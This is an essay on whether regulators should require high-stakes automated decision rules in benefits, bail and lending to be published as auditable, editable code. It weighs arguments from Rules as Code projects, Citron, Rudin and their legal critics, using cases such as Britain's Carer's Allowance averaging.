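# Should regulators require high-stakes AI decision rules to exist as auditable, editable code?

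## What it means to require decision rules as code

Governments and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and who pays a penalty. Each system contains a decision rule, the procedure that turns the facts of a case into an outcome such as "eligible" or "refused". Some reformers want regulators to impose a code requirement, under which high-stakes decision rules must exist as code that outsiders can read, run and correct. They hope this will improve accountability, because people who can see a rule can show that it is wrong and press for a correction. But someone still has to choose the rule and translate the law into code, so the requirement may only move mistakes to those two steps.

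Decision rules are auditable if an outsider can read them, run them on chosen cases and compare the results with the law. They are editable if someone can correct the specific rule that is wrong and leave a record of who changed what and when. "High-stakes" has no agreed boundary. In a statement to US senators (*Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin counts at least bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions as high-stakes. Welfare benefits, which supply most of the evidence, belong on any such list.

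The question arises partly because outsiders often cannot see the software. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefit, describes how its investigators had to simulate the program from the text of the law because they had no access to the source code. Software can also be wrong. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that delay or deny benefits. And even a reader who had every file could not understand some systems, because their logic lies in a mass of numbers that no person wrote.

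### One decision from statute to appeal

Suppose a statute grants a benefit to anyone whose "monthly income over the last three months is below 1,500", and a claimant earned 1,480, 1,510 and 1,490 in those months. The process that decides her case starts long before she applies, when the legislature chooses the statute's wording. The department then makes policy by writing guidance on what counts as income and what to do about a missing payslip. The next step is encoding, which means writing the provision as executable code. "Encoding" also refers to the resulting code. The system collects data about the claimant, executes the code on it and produces an outcome. She receives a notice and can appeal if she disagrees.

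Encoding a rule requires judgment. The French investigators found three kinds of choice that programmers had made without anyone noticing, and named them imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. Where a law also binds private firms, each firm's programmers encode it separately, which can lead to inconsistencies, according to the OECD's *Cracking the Code*.

Errors can also arise at the later stages. A correct rule gives a wrong answer if an employer reports pay in the wrong month. The notice may leave out what mattered. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that US disability examiners must use and that also generates the official explanation of their decisions. If the program has no place for a lawful line of reasoning, the record that a court reads will omit it. Appeals can also be ineffective. In Australia's aged-care system, according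 to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by a member of parliament, reviewers could reassess a person but then had to enter the answers into the same tool and could not change its result. Code that anyone can read would help with the notice, and perhaps with the appeal, but it would not fix pay reported in the wrong month.

Two kinds of error matter most to the argument over the code requirement, and the stage at which they enter tells them apart.

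A translation error is a difference between what the law requires and what the code does. It usually arises when programmers encode the rules, but it can arise at the policy stage if the guidance misstates the law and programmers follow the guidance. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) cites a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no legal text or administrative material.

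A rule-choice error is a fault in the rule itself, which faithful code would reproduce. It arises in the statute, or at the policy stage if the statute leaves the department a choice and the department chooses badly. In New Zealand in 2026, thousands of pensioners and veterans missed a winter heating payment after a law change introduced yearly eligibility reviews. NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026) traces the failure to the winter payment's omission from a list of payments exempt from suspension, so a program that applied the list perfectly would also have stopped the money.

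### Two programs for one sentence

Back to the claimant with 1,480, 1,510 and 1,490. One programmer takes "monthly income over the last three months" to mean the average:

```python
income = [1480, 1510, 1490]
eligible = sum(income) / 3 < 1500      # 1493.33 is below 1500: True
```

Another takes it to mean the income of each month:

```python
income = [1480, 1510, 1490]
eligible = all(month < 1500 for month in income)   # 1510 is not: False
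```

The averaging program grants the benefit and the month-by-month program refuses it. Both programs are short, both run, and a patient reader with no training could follow either. An auditor can therefore establish within minutes which reading the department uses. That is useful, but the auditor cannot tell from the code which reading is right. If a court holds that one reading is correct, the program that uses the other contains a translation error. If the statute leaves the matter open, neither program contains a translation error. The department has then made a choice, and anyone who thinks it too harsh is alleging a rule-choice error.

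The two programs also agree most of the time. If every month is below 1,500, so is the average, so the month-by-month program is never more generous. They differ only for people with uneven pay whose average is under the line but who had at least one month at or above it. A test case is a set of facts together with the outcome the law requires, and a thousand test cases about steady earners would pass under both programs. To tell the programs apart, someone has to think of a case like the woman with the 1,510 month and know what the law requires for her.

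Even careful drafting can leave a rule ambiguous. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, describe an exercise in which the legal scholar Layman Allen found eight possible readings of a provision of the US Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may cancel a sale. Any condition of the form "if x then y" may or may not also mean "if not x then not y", so a passage with N such conditions has 2<sup>N</sup> readings, and three conditions give eight. Courts tend to adopt only one of the eight because other sections of the statute supply context, which a programmer working from the one provision would not have.

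Britain has had a real version of the income dispute for more than twenty years. Carer's Allowance is a weekly benefit for people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week, and they lose all of it in any week when their earnings pass a limit. Regulations allow officials to average fluctuating earnings over a cycle of work, or over five weeks "or such other period" as gives a more accurate figure, but don't say when they must. Liz Sayce's *Independent Review Carers Allowance Overpayments Report* recounts that a social security commissioner held in 2003 that there might be no right answer, and that after a later ruling the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) averaged only forwards, never over earnings already received. It also describes a 2023 case in which another judge saw no automatic bar to averaging backwards. Internal instructions from 2020 were so restrictive that several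 staff told Sayce's review they had never had a case to which averaging applied.

The government admitted in an April 2026 DWP press release, *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, that from April 2015 to September 2025 its guidance on averaging did not accurately reflect the law. It is reviewing more than 200,000 cases, and around 25,000 carers could have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded.

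Officials applied that guidance, and the department is only now exploring whether to automate the calculation. If programmers had encoded the 2020 instructions, their code would have matched the department's functional specification (the document that describes what a program should do without giving its source code). An auditor comparing the two would have found nothing wrong, even though the code departed from the law. But carers had no detailed public account of averaging, and could not tell whether an extra shift would put them over the limit. Published code would at least have shown them which reading the department was using ten years earlier, before many of the debts built up.

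### What can count as code

People wrote the income rule by hand, condition by condition. Most automation in government is still like this, or at least uses tools other than AI, as Chaney's paper points out. The code requirement is easy to state for such rules, because the instructions already exist and the organisation only has to show them. *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable*, a 2024 essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, argues for explicit logic because, at least in principle, one can explain a decision by examining the source code and the relevant data.

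Open-textured legal terms, such as "reasonable excuse", are difficult to capture in hand-written rules because applying them takes judgement in each case. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) lists several decisions that need such judgement, including whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether they have made reasonable efforts. It also warns that Senate committees will check for systems that apply fixed criteria inflexibly where an official ought to weigh the individual case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a common view among Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code.

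Jersey's legislative drafters think the commentators are wrong to assume that code must run from start to finish without a person. Their Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) belongs to the Rules as Code movement, whose members publish laws in a form that computers can execute, alongside or after the ordinary text. The project treats a discretion as one more input. The program stops, a person answers a question such as "was the excuse reasonable?", and the program continues from the answer. That seems right, and it means a code requirement need not abolish judgement. But the published code then no longer contains the whole rule, since the part that decides a hard case may be in an official's head.

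A learned model is a decision rule that a machine-learning procedure fits to past data. Some learned models are interpretable, which means they are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin's example is 2HELPS2B, a score for critically ill patients. Neurologists read certain features from measurements of the brain, add up the points for each, and look up the total in a table to find the risk of a seizure. The whole model would fit on an index card, so people can publish it, work it out by hand and check every step. Editing it is less straightforward than editing the income rule. Anyone could change a 1 to a 2, but the points came from patient data, and a number changed by hand would no longer be based on that data. There is also no statute to compare the score with, so translation error is largely not an issue, and the argument is about whether this is a good rule to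 use.

Under the definitions above, an opaque learned model, such as a large neural network, does not meet the code requirement even if its owner publishes everything. The owner could release the model's numbers and the program that runs it, and outsiders could then test it on cases they choose. But reading the numbers would tell them almost nothing, and nobody could identify which number was responsible for an unfair decision about a particular claimant. *RuleChef* (2026) describes decision logic of this kind as hard to audit or edit directly.

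The distinction is somewhat less clear for language models, because they can be instructed in plain English. A department could publish its instructions to the model and present them as the rule. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that when practitioners add corrective rules to such instructions one after another, the new rules often conflict with the old ones and overturn decisions that the model had previously got right. This is a reason not to accept the instructions as the rule, since editing them to fix one kind of case can change the outcome in others.

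A more promising route is to have the language model write the rule but take no part in applying it, so that only ordinary code is used to decide cases. *RuleChef* works this way. So does *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), in which a single call to a model generates readable decision logic that then runs identically every time. Its test task was picking out promising company founders for venture capital.

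### Four strengths of requirement

People who call for "transparent algorithms" may want very different things. In rising order of strength, a law could tell an organisation to:

1. describe the rule in words;
2. disclose the code in use;
3. publish runnable code with test cases;
4. make no decision that such code does not produce.

A description might tell the claimant that software assesses her recent monthly income, but that is true of both programs, so it wouldn't help her. Disclosure would let an expert find the line of code that tests each month. With runnable code, she could enter her own three figures and see the refusal, then change 1,510 to 1,499 and see that the program no longer refuses her. If the published test cases included people with uneven earnings, everyone would know what result the department thought the law required for them. The ban would also invalidate a refusal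 from any other source, such as an unpublished tool or an opaque model.

Most current legal duties require a description of automated decision-making. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, concerns one such duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. Talbert wants a more searching account of which options a program offers officials and in what order, but says explicitly that this is not a demand for source code.

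Chaney's paper goes further and proposes that agencies publish system weights and pre-launch test results, with narrow exceptions for commercial secrets and rules that people could game. In a survey of 761 of her constituents, nearly 65 per cent supported publishing such details, and nearly 85 per cent supported telling people when a decision about them was automated.

New York City came close to the third strength in 2017. The original bill would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let members of the public submit their own data and receive the results. NYCLU, the state's civil liberties union, urged the council to pass it. Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) reports that Tech:NYC, a group representing technology companies, called it "unworkable" because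 it could force the release of confidential and proprietary information. The council instead passed *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), which set up a task force to make recommendations and did not require any agency to publish code.

Among these proposals, Rudin's is the closest to the ban, but it would allow a black-box model in a high-stakes decision if nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable one. A ban without that exception would rule out opaque models even where they predict better. It would also have to settle whether an official may overrule the code. Australia's aged-care tool shows the risk of forbidding this, since assessors could not replace the program's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The country's Ombudsman found the system unreasonably administered, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman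 Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The dispute is mostly about the two strongest forms of the requirement. An organisation that only has to describe its software, or show the code to an inspector, can keep using the same software. If it must publish code that outsiders can run, it may have to give up trade secrets or replace a supplier. If it must also make its decisions only with such code, it cannot use some kinds of software at all.

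## The case for the requirement

The case for the code requirement comes largely from people who were arguing about other issues. American and Spanish public lawyers worry about secret rules, a computer scientist objects to needlessly complicated prediction models, and civil servants want a better way to draft laws. Few of them ask for the strictest form of the requirement, and each argument depends on a factual claim that could be false.

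### Hidden code is unpublished law

When a US agency makes a rule that binds many people, it usually has to publish a draft and take comments. When it acts against one person, that person gets notice and a hearing. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that agencies with automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without giving people either protection.

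On her account, programmers have to interpret a policy to put it into code, and they routinely change it in the process. The changed rule then applies to everyone whose case goes through the program, so it is in effect a new policy. But programmers have no authority to make policy, and the public, elected officials and the courts cannot see what they did. An appeal may not help a claimant much, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right.

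Citron gives several reasons to expect even careful programmers to change the law when they put it into code. Programming languages have smaller vocabularies than human languages. Few people know both software and welfare law, and governments often hire the same firms for very different programmes. Programmers also like yes-or-no questions. US food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and a programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The options on a form can also change the law. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form, contrary to state law, had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, and staff could not get round this because there was no other way to apply.

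Her remedies go well beyond publishing code:

- Vendors should release their source code to the public, and the federal government could make this a condition of funding. She would allow exceptions for systems such as the "No Fly" list of people barred from flights, where public safety might outweigh transparency.
- Agencies should keep a set of test cases, both ordinary and unexpected, that independent policy experts have designed. They should run them before launch, during implementation and whenever the policy changes.
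- Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Hearing officers should learn that computers make mistakes, and should explain in detail how far they relied on one.
- Review boards should let the public comment on a system's design and testing.
- Agencies should consider not automating policies that never went through public rulemaking. Britain's internal instructions on averaging carers' earnings would be a policy of this kind.

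Citron in effect proposes disclosing the code and requiring tests, but not publishing the tests. In a footnote, Citron wonders whether agencies should keep the test details confidential, since a vendor that knew the cases could write workarounds to pass them. This is a real problem with making the tests public, and one answer would be to publish most of the cases and withhold the rest.

She also considers the objection that if outsiders can point to every interpretation in the code, agencies may have to put all of them through slow and costly public rulemaking. She replies that a plain programming mistake only needs correcting. She accepts that the objection has force when an interpretation amounts to a new rule, as Colorado's question about "beggars" arguably did, and thinks such rules deserve public comment.

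The Spanish public lawyer Boix Palop (2026) takes the argument further in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* ("The opaque use of AI or algorithms by public authorities"). He holds that an algorithm which fixes an authority's answer in advance has the same function as a regulation, so authorities should publish it as fully as they publish regulations. He draws on the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, for whom a legal norm is whatever prescribes or authorises conduct, regardless of its grammatical form. On that view, it doesn't matter whether a norm is written in Spanish or in a programming language. Boix Palop wants authorities to publish the full source code wherever possible. He admits that the comparison is less exact for machine learning, where even the programmers may be unable to predict a result, and in those cases he also asks for the training data and technical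 parameters.

If a program counted as a regulation, a Spanish ministry could not cite intellectual property to keep it secret, because Spanish law excludes laws and regulations from copyright. The foundation Civio argued this in its lawsuit over BOSCO, the program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, but it did not classify the program as a regulation.

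Most Spanish scholars reject it, as Boix Palop acknowledges. His main opponent, Alejandro Huergo Lora, compares BOSCO to a calculator and says that demanding its code to correct an error is as unnecessary as demanding access to an official's mind. The comparison seems weak because a ministry can publish code, unlike an official's mind, and uses the same code to decide thousands of cases.

Both versions of the argument assume that official code departs from the published law, or adds to it, often enough to matter. If a program follows a clear statute, people can learn the rule from the statute and lose little by not seeing the code.

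### One correction repairs every later case

Anyone can test a written rule before it affects a real person. Before launch, a tester could run the month-by-month program on the claimant who earned 1,510 in one month, see the refusal and ask a lawyer whether the statute requires it. If it does not, a programmer can replace one line, and every later claimant with uneven pay gets the right answer. A department that relied on staff to make these decisions would have to retrain all of them, and one that used an opaque learned model would have no line to replace.

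Citron makes this argument on economic grounds. Test cases cost money to design but very little to rerun, so finding a fault before launch is cheaper than finding it through repeated appeals. US courts decide how much procedure a claimant is due with a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the cost of extra procedure against its benefits. In appeals, Citron wants courts to count the benefits to other claimants too. Having an expert examine a benefits program in detail looks far too expensive if it helps only one claimant, but if the expert finds a distorted rule, correcting it could prevent errors in thousands of other cases.

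Corrections could also spread beyond one department. At present, every company and agency that applies a law has to notice an amendment and update its own software. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* proposes an official coded version of the law that their systems could use directly, so that changes would reach all of them almost immediately.

A department could get most of these benefits from code that it kept secret. Disclosure also lets outsiders check the code, which is useful because departments and their contractors skimp on testing. Contractors did not adequately test the Colorado and Texas benefits systems before launch, according to Citron, and a firm that hopes to win with the lowest bid is unlikely to budget for testing. In an example from Rudin's statement to US senators, a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of software for analysing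 DNA mixtures. Concerns about its accuracy then came to light, and the software eventually went out of use.

An error in one line of code also affects everyone the rule covers, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Correcting the code only helps later claimants, so someone still has to review the old decisions, as the DWP is now doing for carers.

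For the argument to work, the test cases must include the awkward ones, someone must know what the law requires in each, and the department must act when it learns of a fault. The department may not act, however. Boix Palop reports that BOSCO was still refusing people entitled to the discount years after Civio had found the problem.

### Opaque models are often unnecessary

The rules discussed so far are written by hand. Rudin writes about learned models and argues mainly that many important decisions don't require an opaque one.

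She divides prediction problems into two kinds. The first uses raw data, such as images and speech. Very complex models help here, and the outcomes are certain, since a picture either contains a chair or doesn't. The second uses tabular data, the kind that would fit in a spreadsheet, to predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime after leaving prison. For the second kind, she says, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning, the method behind large neural networks. If so, an agency could choose an understandable model without losing accuracy.

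From this she derives a rule for regulators that would keep black-box models out of high-stakes decisions that deeply affect a person, "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". The rule applies to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. It would cover at least bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, which she counts as high-stakes. Regulators could also make exceptions if a model is 100% accurate or if humans can easily check the result. The first exception would seldom apply, since a model can hardly be 100% accurate about an uncertain outcome.

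*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposed an earlier, slightly weaker version of the rule, which would ban black boxes where an interpretable model with the same performance "exists". The test in the statement to senators is whether anyone can construct such a model, which is harder for a seller to disprove. The 2018 paper put the burden on companies and would have treated selling a black box as a form of false advertising when an equally accurate interpretable model was available. It suggested paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing the model to the public.

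"Black box" here covers both functions too complicated for any human to understand and functions that are proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company revealed it. So Rudin's rule is about both complexity and secrecy, and the secrecy part overlaps with Citron's complaint.

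Rudin rejects a compromise that many companies offer, which is to keep the black box and supply an explanation of each result. The explanation comes from a second model that approximates the first. If the approximation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell whether theirs is. Judges also need to know what went into a score to account for what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but some may not know this. Typing errors in the data have also affected bail decisions. With a model that fits on an index card, a defendant could redo the sum and find the mistake.

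She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations have no one with the training. She also acknowledges that if regulators applied the rule too broadly, companies might stay out of areas where their products would have helped.

The case for the requirement depends on interpretable models being as accurate as opaque ones for the decisions in question. By 2018, Rudin had worked on many high-stakes applications and had not found one that needed a complete black box. Others would have to confirm this for each kind of decision. The rule also does not specify who judges whether two models are "equally accurate", or on what data.

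### Encoding exposes gaps while the law can still change

*Cracking the Code*, a 2020 OECD paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts, proposes that officials produce the code and the legal text together. Usually, policy staff settle what they want, drafters turn it into legal text, parliament passes it, another department writes operating instructions, and programmers encode the result. Each group has its own vocabulary and can misread the one before. Programmers may be the first to need an exact answer to some question about the law, and by then the law is already in force.

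The primer's best example comes from Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey. New South Wales offered a grant to parents of children aged "four and a half to eighteen". People know well enough what that means, but a computer needs an exact rule. Half of an ordinary year is 182.5 days. If a program counted from the moment of birth, a child born at seven in the morning would reach four and a half at seven in the evening, 182 days after the fourth birthday. A parent who applied at lunchtime that day would be refused, which presumably nobody intended. If a programmer raises the question while the rule is still a draft, the policy staff can choose a date or decide to leave the rule vague. The primer argues only for making ambiguity visible to the people with authority to resolve it.

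Early code also allows simulation. LexImpact, a French tool for members of parliament, shows the likely financial effects of a proposed change to income tax before they vote on it. It uses OpenFisca, a public code model of French tax and benefit law. Simulation can reveal rule-choice errors, such as a law that would take money from people lawmakers meant to protect. Test cases would miss such an error because they only check whether the code matches the law.

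The OECD primer lists other advantages. Mes Aides, a French website that also runs on OpenFisca, could check a person's eligibility for 30 benefits in under seven minutes, which helps people who don't claim because they don't know they can. For a time Washington DC published its laws on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes, and citizens could discuss them there with officials. The primer describes how legislators and even lobbyists might submit amendments the same way, with a public record of who asked for what. The law itself would then be editable in the way reformers want decision rules to be.

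Mohun and Roberts call the approach "somewhat unproven at scale" and warn that it could entrench rigidity or increase compliance with unfair rules. Their paper does not represent the OECD's official views. Six years later, most projects are still pilots, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, and they concentrate on prescriptive rules such as benefit eligibility and tax.

The argument works only if the people who write the code notice gaps and report them. This is in tension with the first argument, in which programmers fill gaps themselves and nobody finds out. The two can both be true only if the programmer's working conditions matter. A programmer working beside a drafter can ask about a gap, while a contractor with a deadline may guess. Timing also matters. The OECD reports that a New Zealand government team that tried to encode existing laws in 2018 found it difficult when the policy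 and legislation had not been written with code in mind. A regulator who demanded code for laws already in force would still uncover gaps, but parliament would have to amend the laws to close them.

### Language models make the code cheaper to write and check

Language models may weaken a longstanding objection to the requirement, which is its cost. In 2008 Citron thought that people with both software skills and policy knowledge would be difficult and expensive to find. A language model can read a statute and write code, so a department may no longer need a large team of such people for every law.

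*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes its authors' own product, the Aethis Eligibility Module, which divides the work in the same way as *RuleChef*. A language model reads legislation, drafts rules as code and labels each rule with the provision it came from. A constraint solver, a program that evaluates logical conditions mechanically, then applies the rules to applicants. Reviewers can use the labels to compare each rule with the relevant paragraph of the statute. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* points out that this approach also saves money, because a department pays to generate the code once, whereas the cost of asking a model about every case rises with the number of cases.

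Language models may help with checking too. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), one component translates a regulation into code, another verifies the translation, and the two repeat the process. The paper's template separates the questions of whether a provision applies, whether someone complied with it and what legal effect follows, so a reviewer can look for a mistake in one part at a time. A welfare charity with no programmers might use similar tools to read a department's published code or devise difficult test cases. This would weaken the objection that hardly anyone outside government could use the code.

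Some results from using AI to write rules from policy are encouraging. The rules that *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) extracted from policy documents closely matched human versions, although the paper warns that models can produce rules that are plausible but wrong. Researchers at Georgetown University ran four experiments on turning US benefits policy into code, announced in the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025). In the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, they advise that humans must review the models' output and that accuracy and equity must come before efficiency.

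Whether the whole process becomes cheaper depends on how hard the mistakes are to find. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model quickly turned English into candidate code, but in three of the four translations that the system accepted, the code ran and its meaning was wrong. In another example, the rules were right but the tests were wrong. Four translations are too few to establish an error rate. But if a lawyer has to compare every line with the statute to catch such errors, much of the money saved on writing the code will be spent on checking it.

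## The case against it and the alternatives opponents prefer

The main critics of coded law are legal scholars, and most of them agree with Danielle Citron that programmers interpret the law when they encode it. Citron concluded that agencies should disclose the code. Few of the critics object to disclosure in itself, but they worry more about how code will affect courts, officials and claimants once it has official standing.

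### Whoever writes the code interprets the law

People can argue about what a statute means until someone applies it, and a court decides if they still disagree. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that code removes this period of argument because enacting, interpreting and applying the rule become a single step. A computer can only follow an instruction whose terms have a definite scope, so a programmer has to settle what each term covers before the first case arrives. For example, a programmer who tests each month's income separately has decided how the rule treats every claimant with uneven pay before any judge has heard an argument about it.

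Keeping a person in the process may not help. Diver points out in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the people who write the code also decide when a human may step in and what that human may change. Lisa Burton Crawford, an Australian legal scholar, adds in *LSPR's Blog Symposium on “Rules as Code”* (Law School Policy Review, 2025) that programmers who fill in details missing from a statute have no constitutional authority to do so and are not accountable for it.

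Diver also cites a New Zealand study by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who argue that an encoding is one interpretation of the law and should not be presented as a translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question the older view of coding as literal translation. Experiments have also measured how much coders disagree over the same text. This complicates auditing, because until a court rules, an auditor has no more authority than the programmer to say which reading is right.

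The best reply is that someone has to interpret the rules in every automated system, whether or not a regulator demands the code. Keeping the code secret leaves the programmer with the same power and prevents anyone else from seeing how they used it. Diver quotes the public lawyer Andrew Le Sueur, who thinks we should treat the app as the law and put it under democratic control like other legislation. This reply seems good as a defense of disclosure, but it is weaker for the strictest form of the requirement, under which an agency may make no decision that the code does not produce. The programmer's reading would then bind everyone until a court intervened.

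Publishing coded rules may also lead readers to mistake one department's interpretation of the law for the law itself. Diver thinks this risk is greatest when code looks like ordinary English, and asks whether coded rules should avoid being human-readable. Unreadable rules would defeat the purpose of the code requirement, because a claimant could no longer find the line of code that led to her refusal. Diver accepts that coded rules can help people if the software makes clear that the rules have limited authority.

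Jersey's legislative drafters, for whom Diver later worked, would keep the interpretations separate. Under CRLP's scheme, the drafting office publishes only the if-then structure visible in the statute. The responsible department adds code for its own interpretation, a regulator adds its guidance, and a bank or advice agency adds its working rules. Each layer rests on more assumptions than the one below and is easier to challenge in court. If Britain had coded Carer's Allowance this way, the restrictions on averaging would have appeared in the department's layer, and carers could have seen that those restrictions did not come from parliament.

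Coded rules also have to be kept up to date. Lawyers describe statutes as "always speaking" because courts can apply old words to new circumstances. Diver fears that coded rules are "never listening", and will keep producing the old answer after an amendment or a judgment until someone updates them. This is a fair warning, but written guidance goes out of date too. The DWP's written guidance on averaging misstated the law for ten years.

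### Judgement may give way to whatever fits in a program

Legislators often choose open-textured terms such as "good faith" on purpose, so that courts can apply them to events nobody foresaw when the law passed. A programmer would have to anticipate those events and write a rule for each, and Hildebrandt argues that the rules would always lag behind. She thinks people whose circumstances don't fit the categories might go to court in large numbers.

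Diver is more concerned with front-line officials. He draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who held that they must stay open to the possibility that a case is special. Denmark instead asks legislators to use simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever possible so that software can handle more cases. In Britain, the Child Poverty Action Group found that the system for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, left officials no room for workarounds such as accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. In Australia, software kept cancelling job-seekers' payments after parliament had given officials discretion not to cancel them.

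Jersey's drafters reply that the program can leave the judgement to a person, just as code for self-defence could leave a jury to decide whether the force was reasonable. They point out that such input is normal, because someone also has to judge whether a fact fits an everyday word the law doesn't define. Coding projects have concentrated on tax and benefits, where computerised registers supply many of the inputs, and this may make human judgement look rarer in law than it is.

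The reply shows that code can leave room for discretion, but not that agencies will want it to. A department automates partly to save staff time, and a program that stops to consult an official in every third case saves much less. Diver fears that governments may neglect policies that code cannot express. He points to the New Zealand team that found existing laws hard to encode, which concluded that policy staff need to have code in mind from the start. He also raises the possibility that officials will quietly work around software they find too rigid. Outsiders who read the published code would then see a procedure the office no longer follows.

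A regulator could require the program to stop wherever the statute calls for judgement, and to record who made the judgement and why. Publishing the code would help enforce this, since a reader could easily spot a fixed threshold where the statute uses the word "reasonable". Matthew Waddington, who leads the Jersey project, told Soni and Adithya (2025) in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion* that he favours introducing coded law in small steps.

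### Text and code can conflict

Suppose a court would read "monthly income" as an average, while the official code tests each month. Whether the claimant whose income was 1,510 in one month should get her benefit then depends on the code's legal status.

If the code is the law, any refusal it produces is correct by definition, and there can be no translation error because there is no separate text to compare with the code. According to CRLP, only a minority of Rules as Code supporters want code to be the law. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes oppose it. In a study summarised in the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), they warn that passing legislation as code would undermine the courts and give the executive too much power. Hildebrandt asks whether a legislature that could not read code could validly enact it. Diver also sees a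 practical difficulty. If a judge ruled on a gap in the code, someone, probably a government programmer, would have to interpret the ruling to encode it. Diver concludes that coded rules should never have legal effect.

If the code is only official guidance, the text prevails and the claimant should win on appeal. Jersey's drafters want the code to have no more force than an explanatory note. The New Zealand authors also insist that code stay subordinate to written law, but they do not oppose coding. They want their country's Resource Management Act redrafted with coding methods, and they ask parliament for more guidance on how to judge whether an automated system is reliable, including whether its interpretation of the law is sound.

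The weakness of guidance is that claimants have to appeal to challenge it, and most people never get to court, where its legal status would matter. The DWP's instructions on averaging did not have the force of law either, yet they determined what many carers received.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would give code limited authority of its own. It describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a scheme for governing AI agents that act for companies. Under AULA, a contract can pair an ordinary clause with one that a computer enforces, and the coded clause need not restate the text. In one example, the text requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", while the coded clause requires it to ask five times a day how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. The coded clause controls what the agent may do at the time, but if the parties later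 dispute their rights, the text prevails unless they have agreed otherwise. The paper suggests that legislation could work the same way, with each coded clause having only the authority that the enacting law gives it.

Pairing avoids the hopeless task of defining "good" in code, but it suits benefits poorly because claimants, unlike companies, do not agree to their coded clauses. A department might pair "reasonable excuse" for a missed appointment with a rule that accepts only a medical certificate. Someone who was at a funeral would lose the money immediately and have to rely on the text to recover it later. Auditing would also be harder, because a difference between text and code would no longer be evidence of a translation error. The auditor would have to determine whether the statute allowed the department to use that rule.

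Of the three, guidance looks like the most suitable status for the code that a regulator might require. Anyone who hears an appeal would also need a guaranteed power to impose the correct result, which reviewers of Australia's aged-care assessments did not have.

### Code leaves out the data and the people

Inspecting a program may reveal little about a system whose behaviour depends on data, because instructions to find patterns in old files can look neutral. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants, using its past admissions as training data. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so.

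The choice of what to predict can also cause unfairness. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that wants software to find good employees and defines them as people who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to be poorer and live further from work, the definition counts against them even if they do the job better.

This objection is much weaker against hand-written rules, which have no training data. For learned models, the obvious answer is to disclose more, as Boix Palop asks. Anyone who could read the employer's definition of a good employee could object to it, but they would still need figures on who gets hired to show that it does harm.

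A program's effect also depends on how staff use it, even when its rules are hand-written. In 1989 the US tax authority, the IRS, tested software that guided its telephone staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. Early results suggested that accuracy rose by 21%. Congress's auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the IRS did more testing. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and concludes that nobody can understand a system's impact by looking at the technology alone. That is correct, because the source code could not have shown the auditors how staff used the software. This is a reason to collect other evidence as well, but it does not justify keeping an agency's code secret.

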